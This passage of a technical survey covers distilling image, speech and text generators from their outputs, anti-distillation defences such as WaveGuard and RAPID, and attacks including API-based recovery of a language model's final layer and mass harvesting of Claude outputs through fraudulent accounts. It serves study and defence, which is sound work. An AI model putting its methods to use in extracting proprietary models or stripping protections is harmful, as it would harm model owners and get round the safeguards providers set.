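Even with these datasets, open models still trail closed ones. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) is a benchmark of edits that require reasoning. On one group of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 72.9, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 68.2, and the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 28.2. The benchmark doesn't test copying directly, since open models differ in their training data, but the gap shows how much open models still have to learn from the newest teachers.

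### Whether the teacher's family mattered

OpenAI has disclosed only part of how GPT-4o makes pictures. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in GPT-4o's architecture and the model as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the architecture undisclosed, and outside observers suspect an additional stage. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best guess was that GPT-4o first drafts the image autoregressively and then passes it to a diffusion model to finish.

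The copiers did not need to settle this question, as the pairings show.

| Teacher | Teacher's family | Student | Student's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, SNGAN, StyleGAN | GAN | PGGAN or SNGAN | GAN |
| GPT-4o | Autoregressive, perhaps with a diffusion stage | Janus-Pro | Autoregressive |
| GPT-4o | Autoregressive, perhaps with a diffusion stage | Bagel, FLUX.1 Kontext | Flow matching |

An autoregressive model was trained on GPT-4o's pictures with a next-token loss, and Bagel was trained on them with a flow-matching loss. In each case, the type of model being trained determined the training method. OpenAI may be able to compute exact probabilities for GPT-4o's image codes, but the copiers couldn't use them because the service returned only pictures.

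A copy might still be slightly more accurate when the teacher and student belong to the same family. Testing this would require training the same student on equally good teachers from different families, with the same prompts. None of these studies did so, and their results are hard to compare because they started from different models.

### Altering pictures to spoil training

Hu and Pang tested several ways to make a GAN's outputs less useful to a copier. One was to return pictures generated from points on a line between two of the requested noise vectors, which made the pictures more alike. Others were to add random noise to the pictures, blur them or compress them. These changes left the students, the models trained on those pictures, further from the real training photographs. Adding noise was among the most reliable defences, but Hu and Pang note that a copier might remove it. They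 found little protection against copying the teacher, the original GAN, except limiting the number of pictures. An SNGAN student trained on only 10,000 samples stayed more than 10 FID points from both its teacher and the real faces.

A large service can hardly limit its output to 10,000 pictures. Many providers prohibit customers from using their pictures to train competing models, but *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such terms do not technically prevent it. A small-scale copier also looks much like any other customer. Two defences from 2026 therefore make changes to every picture that people hardly notice but that disrupt training.

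Both exploit the fact that a latent diffusion student learns from an encoder's compressed array for each picture, not from the pixels. If tiny changes to the pixels change the array a lot, the student learns to draw something other than what people see.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, introduced WaveGuard in May. It is a separate network that processes each finished picture x and returns x + δ, where no value of δ exceeds 8 on the 255-point brightness scale. Training minimizes

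‖E(x + δ) − E(m)‖²,

where E is the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, and m is a fixed black-and-white target picture. To the encoder, every protected picture then looks more like m. The network handles coarse shapes and fine details separately to keep the changes faint, and it practises on blurred and compressed pictures so that the protection survives such processing.

RAPID, published in September, needs no separate network. The provider retrains the service's own decoder. It can't know which encoder a copier will use, so it chooses an open autoencoder as a stand-in. Wang and colleagues then minimize

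1000 · visible change − (10/11) · array change − (1/11) · colour change.

The first term compares the new decoder's picture with the original decoder's and penalizes differences beyond set tolerances. The second measures the distance between the arrays that the stand-in's encoder produces for the two pictures. The third measures how much the colours shift when the stand-in decodes the altered picture's array. Without the third term, the new decoder learned changes that moved the array but had little effect on the reconstructed picture.

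WaveGuard pulls all pictures towards a target, while RAPID pushes each one away from its own original. Wang and colleagues explain why a target works poorly when a single decoder must protect every picture. Suppose an adjustment to the decoder moves the arrays of two pictures equally in the same direction, and their targets lie 5 units away on opposite sides. The total squared error is then smallest when the arrays don't move at all. If the goal is only to move away from the original, any large movement works for both pictures.

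### What the defences achieve

Gao and colleagues tested WaveGuard against the imitation of painting styles. They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to each of 28 artists, generated pictures in that style, and used them to train students. WaveGuard lowered the style-similarity score between teacher and student from 0.830 to 0.640 when the students were trained with DreamBooth, and from 0.792 to 0.500 with Textual Inversion. Mist, an older method, protected better, lowering the scores to 0.460 and 0.440. But it altered the pictures more, typically changing brightness values by about 6 points out of 255, compared with about 4 for WaveGuard.

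Wang and colleagues tested RAPID with four latent diffusion teachers and four kinds of subject. In each test, they trained a student based on the open model SSD-1B on 500 pictures. With PixArt as the teacher and animal faces as the subject, the student scored 3.10 out of 5 for quality after training on normal pictures and 1.59 after training on protected ones. For human faces, the scores were 4.18 and 1.91. Students trained on protected pictures produced images with striped backgrounds and wrong colours. RAPID's visible changes to the service's own pictures were about 4 to 5 brightness points out of 255, similar to WaveGuard's.

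RAPID and WaveGuard's main advantage over earlier methods such as Glaze and PhotoGuard is speed. The earlier methods compute a new alteration for every picture through hundreds of small corrections. Wang and colleagues found that they took about two minutes per picture and used 33 gigabytes of graphics memory. RAPID adds no delay, because its altered decoder does the same amount of computation as the original. WaveGuard takes 0.025 seconds per picture, compared with 18 to 20 seconds for the two older methods in its tests, which used smaller pictures and different hardware than Wang and colleagues did.

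A copier can try to weaken the protection by processing the pictures before training on them. The table shows how well this worked. Lower values mean stronger protection, and the two columns use different measures.

| Pictures the student learned from | WaveGuard: style similarity | RAPID: quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.859 | 3.10 |
| Protected | 0.613 | 1.59 |
| Protected, then JPEG compression | 0.760 | 2.59 |
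| Protected, then blurred | 0.688 | – |
| Protected, then cropped | – | 1.87 |
| Protected, then random noise added | – | 2.74 |
| Protected, then purified | 0.825 | 2.39 |

Purification with DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model, removed most of WaveGuard's effect. Wang and colleagues tried a weaker kind of purification against RAPID, using another autoencoder to compress and rebuild the picture, and about half the effect remained. JPEG compression removed about two thirds of RAPID's effect on quality, and added noise removed three quarters. A training method designed to resist such alterations raised the score to 2.31 and lowered the student's FID from 133 to 66, close to the 60 of a student trained on normal pictures.

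WaveGuard and RAPID gave different results when clean pictures were mixed in. When 8 out of 10 pictures were clean, WaveGuard barely affected the student, whose style similarity was 0.816, compared with 0.844 when all the pictures were clean. When 5 out of 10 were clean, the style similarity was as low as when none were. RAPID still lowered the quality score to 2.54 when only a fifth of the pictures were protected. A detector based on the features of the image-recognition model CLIP did no better than guessing at telling protected pictures from normal ones.

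The comparison with "normal" students hides a weakness in the RAPID experiments, which is that training on unprotected pictures usually made the student worse too. SSD-1B scored 4.63 on animal faces before any copying and 3.10 after training on PixArt's unprotected pictures. In 15 of the 16 combinations of teacher and subject, a student trained on normal outputs scored worse than the untouched model. RAPID therefore made an already harmful training run more harmful. The experiments leave open whether it would stop a copier whose training was working, as training did for Janus-4o and Echo-4o. Those two students learned from 91,000 and 180,000 pictures, while the RAPID students learned from 500, and most of the RAPID students updated only a small set of added weights.

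WaveGuard's tests are narrower still, covering only the imitation of a painter's style by student models that were each trained on a few pictures. The protection carried over from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to students based on version 2.1, where it lowered style similarity from 0.845 to 0.663, but the two models are closely related.

Wang and colleagues found that protection designed for one autoencoder transferred poorly to very different types, so a student with a very different encoder is harder to disrupt. Training the decoder against several autoencoders at once helped, though the evidence for this is only example pictures. RAPID also requires a teacher with a decoder of this kind, so it does not directly apply to diffusion models that work on pixels. It protects only the pictures, and Wang and colleagues say it may fail if a copier can obtain the teacher's denoising predictions or compressed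 arrays, which are produced before the altered decoder is applied.

The alterations can affect other users as well as copiers. Someone who buys a picture and edits it with a latent diffusion program passes it through the same kind of encoder that the defence is designed to mislead.

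## Copying speech and music generators

In 2017, researchers at Google and DeepMind trained a fast copy of their own speech generator, WaveNet, using the exact probabilities WaveNet assigns to recordings. Outsiders who copy a commercial speech service don't have these probabilities, so they must learn only from the audio it produces.

### Distilling WaveNet

WaveNet is an autoregressive model of the raw waveform, so it can compute the probability of a finished recording in one pass but has to generate new speech one number, or timestep, at a time. On an Nvidia P100 processor it produced 172 timesteps per second. One second of high-quality speech has 24,000 timesteps, so it took about 140 seconds to generate.

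To make WaveNet fast enough for Google Assistant, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, trained an inverse autoregressive flow to replace it. Because such a flow is slow to evaluate recordings it didn't generate, they minimized the reverse KL divergence, which needs only the student's own waveforms. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student turns random noise into a short waveform, guided by the sounds, durations and pitch of a given text.
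2. The teacher processes this waveform in one parallel pass and returns its distribution for every timestep.
3. The program estimates the divergence and works out how a small change to each timestep would affect it.
4. Backpropagation turns this into a change to the student's weights, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The divergence has two parts:

KL(S, T) = average of −log T(x) over the student's waveforms − entropy of S.

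The first part falls when the teacher assigns higher probability to the student's waveforms. The entropy measures how varied the student's output is. It is easy to compute because the student's distribution at each timestep is logistic, a bell-shaped curve with entropy log s + 2, where s is the curve's width.

Without the entropy term, the student would learn to produce silence. Suppose the teacher models pure hiss, in which every timestep is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The most probable waveform is then silence, with every value at zero. Over one second, its log-density is about 12,000 nats higher than that of a typical hiss. If the student draws each timestep from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the first part of the divergence is s²/2 per timestep, apart from constants, which is lowest at s = 0. Subtracting the entropy, log s,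 moves the minimum to s = 1, the teacher's value. Van den Oord and colleagues report that speech has the same problem, because WaveNet's most probable waveforms are almost completely silent, even when the model is given text to read.

The teacher's probabilities also have to be differentiable, or the third step fails. The original WaveNet chose the value at each timestep from 256 levels and gave each level a separate probability, so there was no way to calculate how the probability changes when the value moves slightly. The new teacher used a mixture of ten logistic curves, which is differentiable everywhere. The mixture also made it practical to model 16-bit audio, which has 65,536 levels.

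### Whispering

Training on the divergence alone did not produce natural speech. The student tended to produce whispered speech, and quiet audio was enough to keep the divergence low. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore added a power loss, which compares the power in each frequency band of the student's audio with that in a human recording of the same text. A second loss penalized bad pronunciation by comparing features from a network that recognizes speech sounds. A third favored waveforms that were more probable given their own text than given a randomly chosen text.

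Listeners compared the student, trained with different combinations of these losses, with an older system that joins recorded fragments of speech. When the student was trained with the divergence and the power loss, listeners preferred it 60% of the time, preferred the older system 15% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Adding the pronunciation loss changed these figures to 66% and 10%. Adding the third loss made no clear difference to preferences but reduced noise.

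The finished student generated more than 500,000 timesteps per second, about 2,900 times as many as its teacher and 20 times faster than real time. Listeners gave both models an average of 4.41 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.19 for the older system. A student that used only a few of the teacher's intonations could sound just as natural, so equal ratings do not show that the two models have the same distribution. The student also learned partly from human recordings, through the power loss. Its developers had ideal conditions for copying, with access to the teacher's weights and training data and the freedom to choose the teacher's output distribution.

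### Simpler losses and an objection

At Baidu, Ping, Peng and Chen (2018), in *ClariNet*, simplified the calculation by giving both models a normal distribution at each timestep. Parallel WaveNet had to estimate the divergence at each timestep from several random draws. For two normal distributions there is an exact formula:

KL = log(σT/σS) + [σS² − σT² + (μT − μS)²] / (2σT²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the teacher (T) or the student (S).

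WaveNet's predictions are often so narrow that dividing by their variance, σT², causes numerical problems. If the means agree, the divergence for a single timestep is about 197 nats when the student's distribution is 20 times too wide, but only 2.5 nats when it is 20 times too narrow. Ping and colleagues added the term 4 · (log σT − log σS)², which is about 36 in both cases and quickly brings the two widths together.

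Their student also produced whispered speech when they trained it with the divergence alone. They found that Parallel WaveNet's power loss, averaged over a whole clip, worked only because the training clips were about a third of a second long. For longer clips, they compared the student's frequencies with those in a human recording every 12.5 milliseconds. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence at each timestep barely changed the naturalness ratings, which were 4.16 for reverse KL and 4.12 for forward KL. The waveforms came from the student in both versions, so this forward KL differs from the one a copier minimizes by training on a teacher's samples.

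Fast sampling required a deeper network. The ClariNet student had 60 layers, and its teacher had 20. Van den Oord and colleagues explain the need for depth with the Fibonacci series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. An autoregressive model can compute the next number from the last two. An inverse autoregressive flow receives only the noise that produced its earlier outputs, not the outputs themselves, so it has to use noise from much further back.

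Huang and colleagues attributed the whispering to the reverse KL, which makes a student slow to spread out from the teacher's most probable outputs. If so, the teacher should, on average, assign higher probability to the student's samples than to its own. They found this in experiments with normal distributions, and the gap grew as the number of dimensions rose from 4 to 64. The owner of an autoregressive teacher can run the same check, since the teacher can quickly compute the average for both sets of samples.

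In the speech experiment, instructive training used noise that the teacher had computed from human recordings. The resulting student did not produce whispered speech, unlike one trained with ClariNet's loss. The evidence is a set of audio examples, without listening scores. The method works even if the student has no density formula.

Later developers mostly stopped using a teacher model. Parallel WaveGAN (2019) and HiFi-GAN (2020) are vocoders, networks that turn a coarse description of a sound into a waveform. They learn from recordings by training against discriminators, with an additional loss that compares frequencies. This comparison, which had kept Parallel WaveNet's output from sounding like whispering, became a central part of training. Like other GANs, these vocoders have no usable density, but they can learn from any recordings, including recordings of another speech generator's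 output.

### Kokoro-82M

The developer hexgrad released Kokoro, a small open speech generator with 82 million parameters, in December 2024. According to its model card (hexgrad, 2024), the training audio included public-domain recordings, recordings under permissive licences, and synthetic speech from closed commercial systems run by large providers. The first version, v0.19, used less than 100 hours of audio in total.

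Version 1.0 followed in January 2025 and was trained on a few hundred hours of audio. The updated model card, *Kokoro 82M* (hexgrad, 2025), reports that training both versions took a total of 1,000 hours on A100 processors and cost about $1,000. Training may not have started from random weights, because the first card names an existing speech model as the base.

The recordings can be cheap too. According to the card, 1,000 characters of text give about a minute of speech. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* lists OpenAI's TTS-1 HD at $30 per million characters, so 100 hours of speech would cost about $180.

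Kokoro combines the design of StyleTTS 2, an open speech model from 2023, with the ISTFTNet vocoder, and leaves out the diffusion stage. A separate program first converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, so the network has less to learn. The network then generates the waveform without producing it one token at a time. The network has no formula for the waveform's density, so nobody can check the copy by computing the likelihood it assigns to new recordings from the commercial services.

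Kokoro's results in listening comparisons are mixed. Its first version led one public ranking when it came out, according to its model card. In the final standings of a larger ranking, *TTS Arena (Legacy)* (mrfakename, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024), v0.19 was sixth and v1.0 seventh out of 25 systems, behind five proprietary ones. On Artificial Analysis's newer leaderboard, which includes models released up to July 2026, v1.0 is 48th out of 92. The ratings there predict that listeners would prefer v1.0 (1,055) to TTS-1 HD (1,102) about 43% of the time and to StyleTTS 2 (884) about 73% of the time. Kokoro's speech costs about a fortieth as much as TTS-1 HD's.

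Kokoro's advantage over StyleTTS 2 doesn't show how much it gained from commercial speech, because the two models also differ in their other data and in how they process text. The share of synthetic audio is unknown. In the discussion post *Philosophy*, hexgrad says only that the training mix "heavily favors synthetic data", and in *Post-Training Thoughts* describes using such data to "effectively distill larger models", again without giving figures.

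Each provider's share of the training data is also unknown. Before training v1.0, hexgrad, in *[DATA] Synthetic Data Trade Offer*, asked volunteers for speech from OpenAI, Google's Gemini and ElevenLabs. Anyone who supplied at least one approved hour of a voice would receive a version of that voice for Kokoro. Because this was only a request, it doesn't establish what the final dataset contained. If many volunteers each contribute an hour, a provider would struggle to tell them from ordinary customers.

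Some of Kokoro's weaknesses come directly from its training data. *Curb Your Expectations*, a note on the model's limits, describes the data as mostly neutral synthetic speech with almost no laughter, so the model probably can't laugh. It would also do poorly at very angry or sad speech.

### A controlled comparison

In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the kind of comparison that is missing for Kokoro. Their student model was Matcha-TTS, a flow-matching model with 21 million parameters. They trained it either on about 100 hours of human speech or on a similar amount of synthetic speech from one of three much larger open models. The student learned only from recordings, as a copier's model would, although they did not present the work as an attack.

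The table gives results on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. Word errors are the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. Quality is an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. Similarity measures how well the model imitates a voice from a sample, and higher scores are better.

| Source of training speech | Word errors: teacher | Word errors: student | Quality: teacher | Quality: student | Similarity: teacher | Similarity: student |
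|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | 4.4 | – | 3.74 | – | 0.39 |
| XTTS-v2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| CosyVoice2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| ChatTTS | 9.4 | 9.0 | 3.55 | 3.18 | – | 0.28 |

The student of XTTS-v2 made fewer word errors than both its teacher and the student trained on human speech, but it was much worse than its teacher at imitating voices. The recognizer made 5.4% errors even on the original human recordings, so a low error rate does not mean that speech sounds human. Choosing a better teacher did not help on every measure. CosyVoice2 had the fewest errors of the three teachers, but its student made more errors than the student trained on human speech.

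Zhou and colleagues attribute the success of synthetic speech partly to its lack of background noise. When they varied the requests they sent to XTTS-v2, word errors fell little beyond about 50 speakers, while voice similarity kept rising until about 500. Variety in the text mattered less. A set of only 285 different texts, read repeatedly in different voices, worked almost as well as a full set because it already covered 68 of the 69 phonemes they counted in English. A copier training a small student like this one would do better to request more voices than more texts.

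### Audio tokens and their decoders

WaveNet's exact waveform probabilities are unusual among current systems. Many large speech generators use a language model to predict audio tokens and a separate decoder to turn them into audio. Each token is an entry in a learned codebook and describes a short piece of sound. XTTS-v2 and CosyVoice2 predict discrete tokens like these, while other autoregressive systems predict continuous vectors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark for both types in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*.

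Music generators use similar components. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) describes audio codecs, which compress and reconstruct sound, as critical parts of MusicLM, MusicGen and MeLoDy. MusicLDM instead runs diffusion on compressed audio.

As with image codes, the language model's exact probabilities apply to the tokens, not to the waveform. A system that uses 50 tokens per second from a codebook of 1,024 entries can produce 2^500 different token sequences for one second of sound. One second of 16-bit audio with 24,000 timesteps has 2^384,000 possible waveforms. If the decoder is deterministic, as GAN decoders often are, each token sequence decodes to one waveform, so almost every real recording has probability zero under the system.

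A diffusion or flow-matching decoder adds fresh noise, so one token sequence can lead to many waveforms. If the decoder works directly on the waveform, its density is

p(x) = sum over all token sequences c of p(c) · p(x | c).

The sum has 2^500 terms for every second of sound, and each term requires a computationally intensive density calculation for the decoder. Any single term gives a lower bound on the sum. In systems where the decoder produces a coarse description of the sound and a GAN vocoder turns it into audio, not even one term can be computed.

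The owner of such a system therefore can't apply Parallel WaveNet's loss to a finished waveform. Applying it to the tokens is also difficult, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly to raise their probability. Distilling the language model and the decoder separately is easier, but requires the weights of both. An outsider can convert purchased recordings into tokens with an open codec and train an autoregressive student on them by maximum likelihood. The student can compute exact probabilities for these tokens, which may differ from the teacher's tokens.

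### Few studies of extraction

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that systematically copied a speech or music generator through its public interface. Earlier extraction research on audio mostly attacked encoders, which turn a recording into a list of features, and classifiers, which assign it a label. These models return the same output every time they receive the same recording, so a copier can train a student model to reproduce that output. A speech generator can read the same sentence in many ways, so matching its whole distribution of readings takes many samples.

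Recent work on audio generators mostly tests whether a particular recording was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it does not produce a copy of the generator. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) sends a track's caption to a music service and compares the result with the track. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) studies which combinations of text and reference speech best reveal a speech model's training data. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) uses the model's weights to measure how hard it is to disrupt the generation of a track, and does not need likelihoods.

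Other researchers help owners trace their models and recordings. Liu and colleagues' watermark identifies the user who requested each recording. A detector recovered the watermark with an average accuracy of 87.6% after other models had reconstructed the audio. This could help a provider find out which accounts supplied the recordings in a training set, but it would not prevent anyone from training on them.

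*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for identifying stolen speech models that copy a voice from a reference clip. The owner subtly alters a clip of one speaker so that the protected model, or a modified version of it, imitates a different speaker. An unrelated model should not make this mistake. Across five speech systems, the test succeeded in 96.4% of queries, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

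They consider the threat of leaked weights. They assume that the thief keeps the part of the model that analyses the reference clip, because replacing it would cost about as much as training from scratch and leave no financial motive for the theft. But a copier who starts from recordings never receives that part and trains a whole model anyway. Training Kokoro, a small model, cost about $1,000. Kokoro doesn't accept reference clips, so the owner of a commercial system could not run the test on it.

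## Copying text generators

Most language models compute a probability for every token they generate, but the companies that sell access to them decide whether customers see it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now return only text for many of their most capable models.

### What the services return

Services that reveal probabilities report them as logarithms, called logprobs. A complete answer would give a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, at each position in the text. These services offer at most a top-k list, which gives the logprobs of the chosen token and the k most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a maximum k of 20.

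An OpenAI model returns log-probabilities only if it answers without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so their users get no probabilities. A model can also return log-probabilities for fewer tokens than the documentation suggests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that some earlier models returned a value for the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

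Google introduced log-probabilities and withdrew them within about a year. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* in July 2025. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page still documented it that December but no longer did by July 2026. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly failed after working normally. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's developer forum, which does not cover Gemini 4, was that the change was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

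Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to Claude that accepts requests written for OpenAI's service. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. Since Claude 4.7, it also fixes the temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.99, so the sampler leaves out the least likely tokens at each step, up to 1% of the total probability. A copier therefore receives text from nearly the same distribution that the network computes.

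The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Models | Log-probabilities available to the user |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 tokens per position, with reasoning switched off |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | None |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen token and top alternatives, according to J_Kvt |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None |
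| Models with downloadable weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b | All, because users run the model themselves |

### What probabilities add

Suppose after some prompt the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the student gives each 0.5. In maximum-likelihood training, the gradient for A's logit (its value before normalization) is the student's probability for A minus a target. If the copier knows the teacher's probabilities, the target is 0.6 and the gradient is −0.1, which raises A's probability slightly. If the copier has only one sampled token, the target is 1 when the token is A and 0 when it is B, so the gradient is −0.5 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%.

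These values also average to −0.1, so both methods lead to the same student in the long run. But the estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.49, nearly five times the size of the correct gradient. The copier would need 2,400 samples from the same prompt to reduce the standard error to 0.01, whereas one response with log-probabilities gives the exact value.

The advantage is smaller when the teacher gives one token a probability close to 1. If A has a probability of 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.10, and a single sample gives the copier almost all the information it needs. This happens often in computer programs and calculations, where the earlier tokens almost completely determine many of the later ones.

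Log-probabilities also help check the copy. If the service returns the log-probability of each chosen token, their sum is the teacher's log-likelihood for the text, which a copier with only samples doesn't know. Subtracting the student's log-likelihood for the same text gives an estimate of the forward KL divergence.

A top-k list covers only text that the teacher has just generated, so it still cannot serve as an evaluator. Computing reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for text that the student wrote. To get it, the copier would have to request a continuation from the teacher at every point in that text, which takes 500 requests for 500 tokens. Even then, the student's next token might not be among the 20 listed.

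### How outputs reveal the network's width

Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the network's structure. A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W to get one logit per token in the vocabulary. The length of h, called the network's hidden width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary.

Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2. If the hidden vector is (a, b), the last layer might return the logits

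a, b, a + b, a − b.

The hidden vector (2, 1) gives 2, 1, 3, 1, and (1, 3) gives 1, 3, 4, −2. In every output, the third number is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. Each output has four numbers, but all the outputs lie in a two-dimensional plane. Someone who never sees a hidden vector can discover this by collecting outputs and counting how many are linearly independent, which will never be more than 2.

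Log-probabilities differ from logits by the same constant for every token at a given position, so subtracting one token's value from all the others removes it. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, its logits lie in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions. After 4,096 linearly independent outputs have been collected, every new output is a linear combination of them, apart from rounding errors. The same outputs also determine the output matrix W up to an unknown change of coordinates, because a change in W can be cancelled by a matching change in the hidden state h.

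Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on commercial services. OpenAI's interface returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's logit. Using both features, the researchers could reconstruct complete output vectors. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, but kept it confidential, and estimated that recovering the model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

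OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response. One remedy is to calculate the reported log-probabilities before applying the bias, so that customers can still steer the output but can't use the bias to find the log-probabilities of other tokens. OpenAI still lists the bias setting in its reference.

The recovered layer is only the last step of the computation. It can't generate text without the rest of the network, which the method doesn't reveal.

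### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long reasoning text before they answer, and the service hides it. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then a sum over every reasoning text z that the model could have written:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number, and the model can reason in only two ways. With probability 0.7 it tries dividing by 7, finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and answers "no" with probability 0.99. With probability 0.3 it stops after trying 2, 3 and 5, and answers "no" with probability only 0.2. The total probability of "no" is

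0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.753.

If the service returned the answer's probability in the usual way, the user would see 0.99 or 0.2, depending on which reasoning the model had written, but never 0.753. A value of 0.2 would also reveal that the model had not found the factor 7 in its hidden reasoning. This would be a good reason to withhold log-probabilities from reasoning models, though OpenAI gives no reason in its guide.

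The model's owner can compute the exact probability of a reasoning text and an answer together, which is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 for the first path. For a real model, the owner cannot compute the exact probability of the answer alone, because 1,000 reasoning tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^5,000 paths. The owner can only estimate it by generating many reasoning texts and averaging the answer's probability after each. In the example, 100 reasoning texts give a standard error of about 0.036. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiating the result gives a lower bound of 0.61, similar to the bounds for diffusion models.

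These estimates work for short answers such as "no". For a page of text, most reasoning paths would give that exact wording a tiny probability, and a few rare paths could contribute most of the total. Estimating a GAN's likelihood from random noise vectors fails for the same reason.

In terms of the likelihood of its visible output, a language model that hides its reasoning is therefore more like a diffusion model than a plain autoregressive one. A copier can still train a student on the model's answers. But in this example, a student trained only on the answers learns that "no" is right about three quarters of the time, not that dividing by 7 gives the answer. Anthropic says that its API can return a summary of Claude's reasoning. A summary may contain the useful step, but a student trained on it learns to write summaries rather than the original reasoning.

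### Are samples enough?

The AI researcher Stanislav Fort argued in July 2026 that distillation without output probabilities is very inefficient. The gradient example supports this for a single uncertain token, but it is weaker evidence about copying a whole model. The student uses the same weights for all prompts, so the noise from one sample partly cancels against the noise from thousands of similar ones. The student also usually starts as a capable language model, and the copier may not need the teacher's exact probabilities.

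The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a speech-recognition network on 3% of the available data. It classified 44.5% of test frames correctly when trained with ordinary labels, and 57.0% when trained with a teacher's probabilities as targets. A network trained with ordinary labels on all the data reached 58.9%. But the teacher had also learned from the full dataset, so its probabilities carried information from recordings that the student never saw. A fair test of Fort's point would compare training on the teacher's probabilities with training on samples drawn from them.

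*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to this for language models. Students trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities generally scored about the same as students trained only on texts the teacher had generated. The probabilities were more useful for training with reverse KL on the student's own texts, which did better in most of the tests and can't be done with the teacher's samples alone.

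Samples alone can transfer much of a teacher's ability when they include its reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1, using only the text. A student with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model reached 47.0% after extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher.

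Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples in *s1*. They fine-tuned a similar open model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model whose reasoning was visible at the time. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8, and 17 when they also made it reason for longer. Since a thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, the model probably had most of the required knowledge already and learned to use it in longer chains of reasoning.

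Student models gain less from copying when they lack the teacher's knowledge. Zhao and colleagues cite research as showing that people can replicate performance like GPT-3.5's with minimal resources. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues dispute such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the students had picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little or none of the gap in factual knowledge and other abilities that the training examples did not cover well. The researchers concluded that a better starting model helped more than additional imitation data.

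These results are consistent with Fort's claim about efficiency, since a copier with full probabilities might have needed fewer examples in every case. But they contradict any stronger claim that text without probabilities is nearly useless for copying.

### Reports of large-scale collection

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

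| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and rewriting politically sensitive requests |

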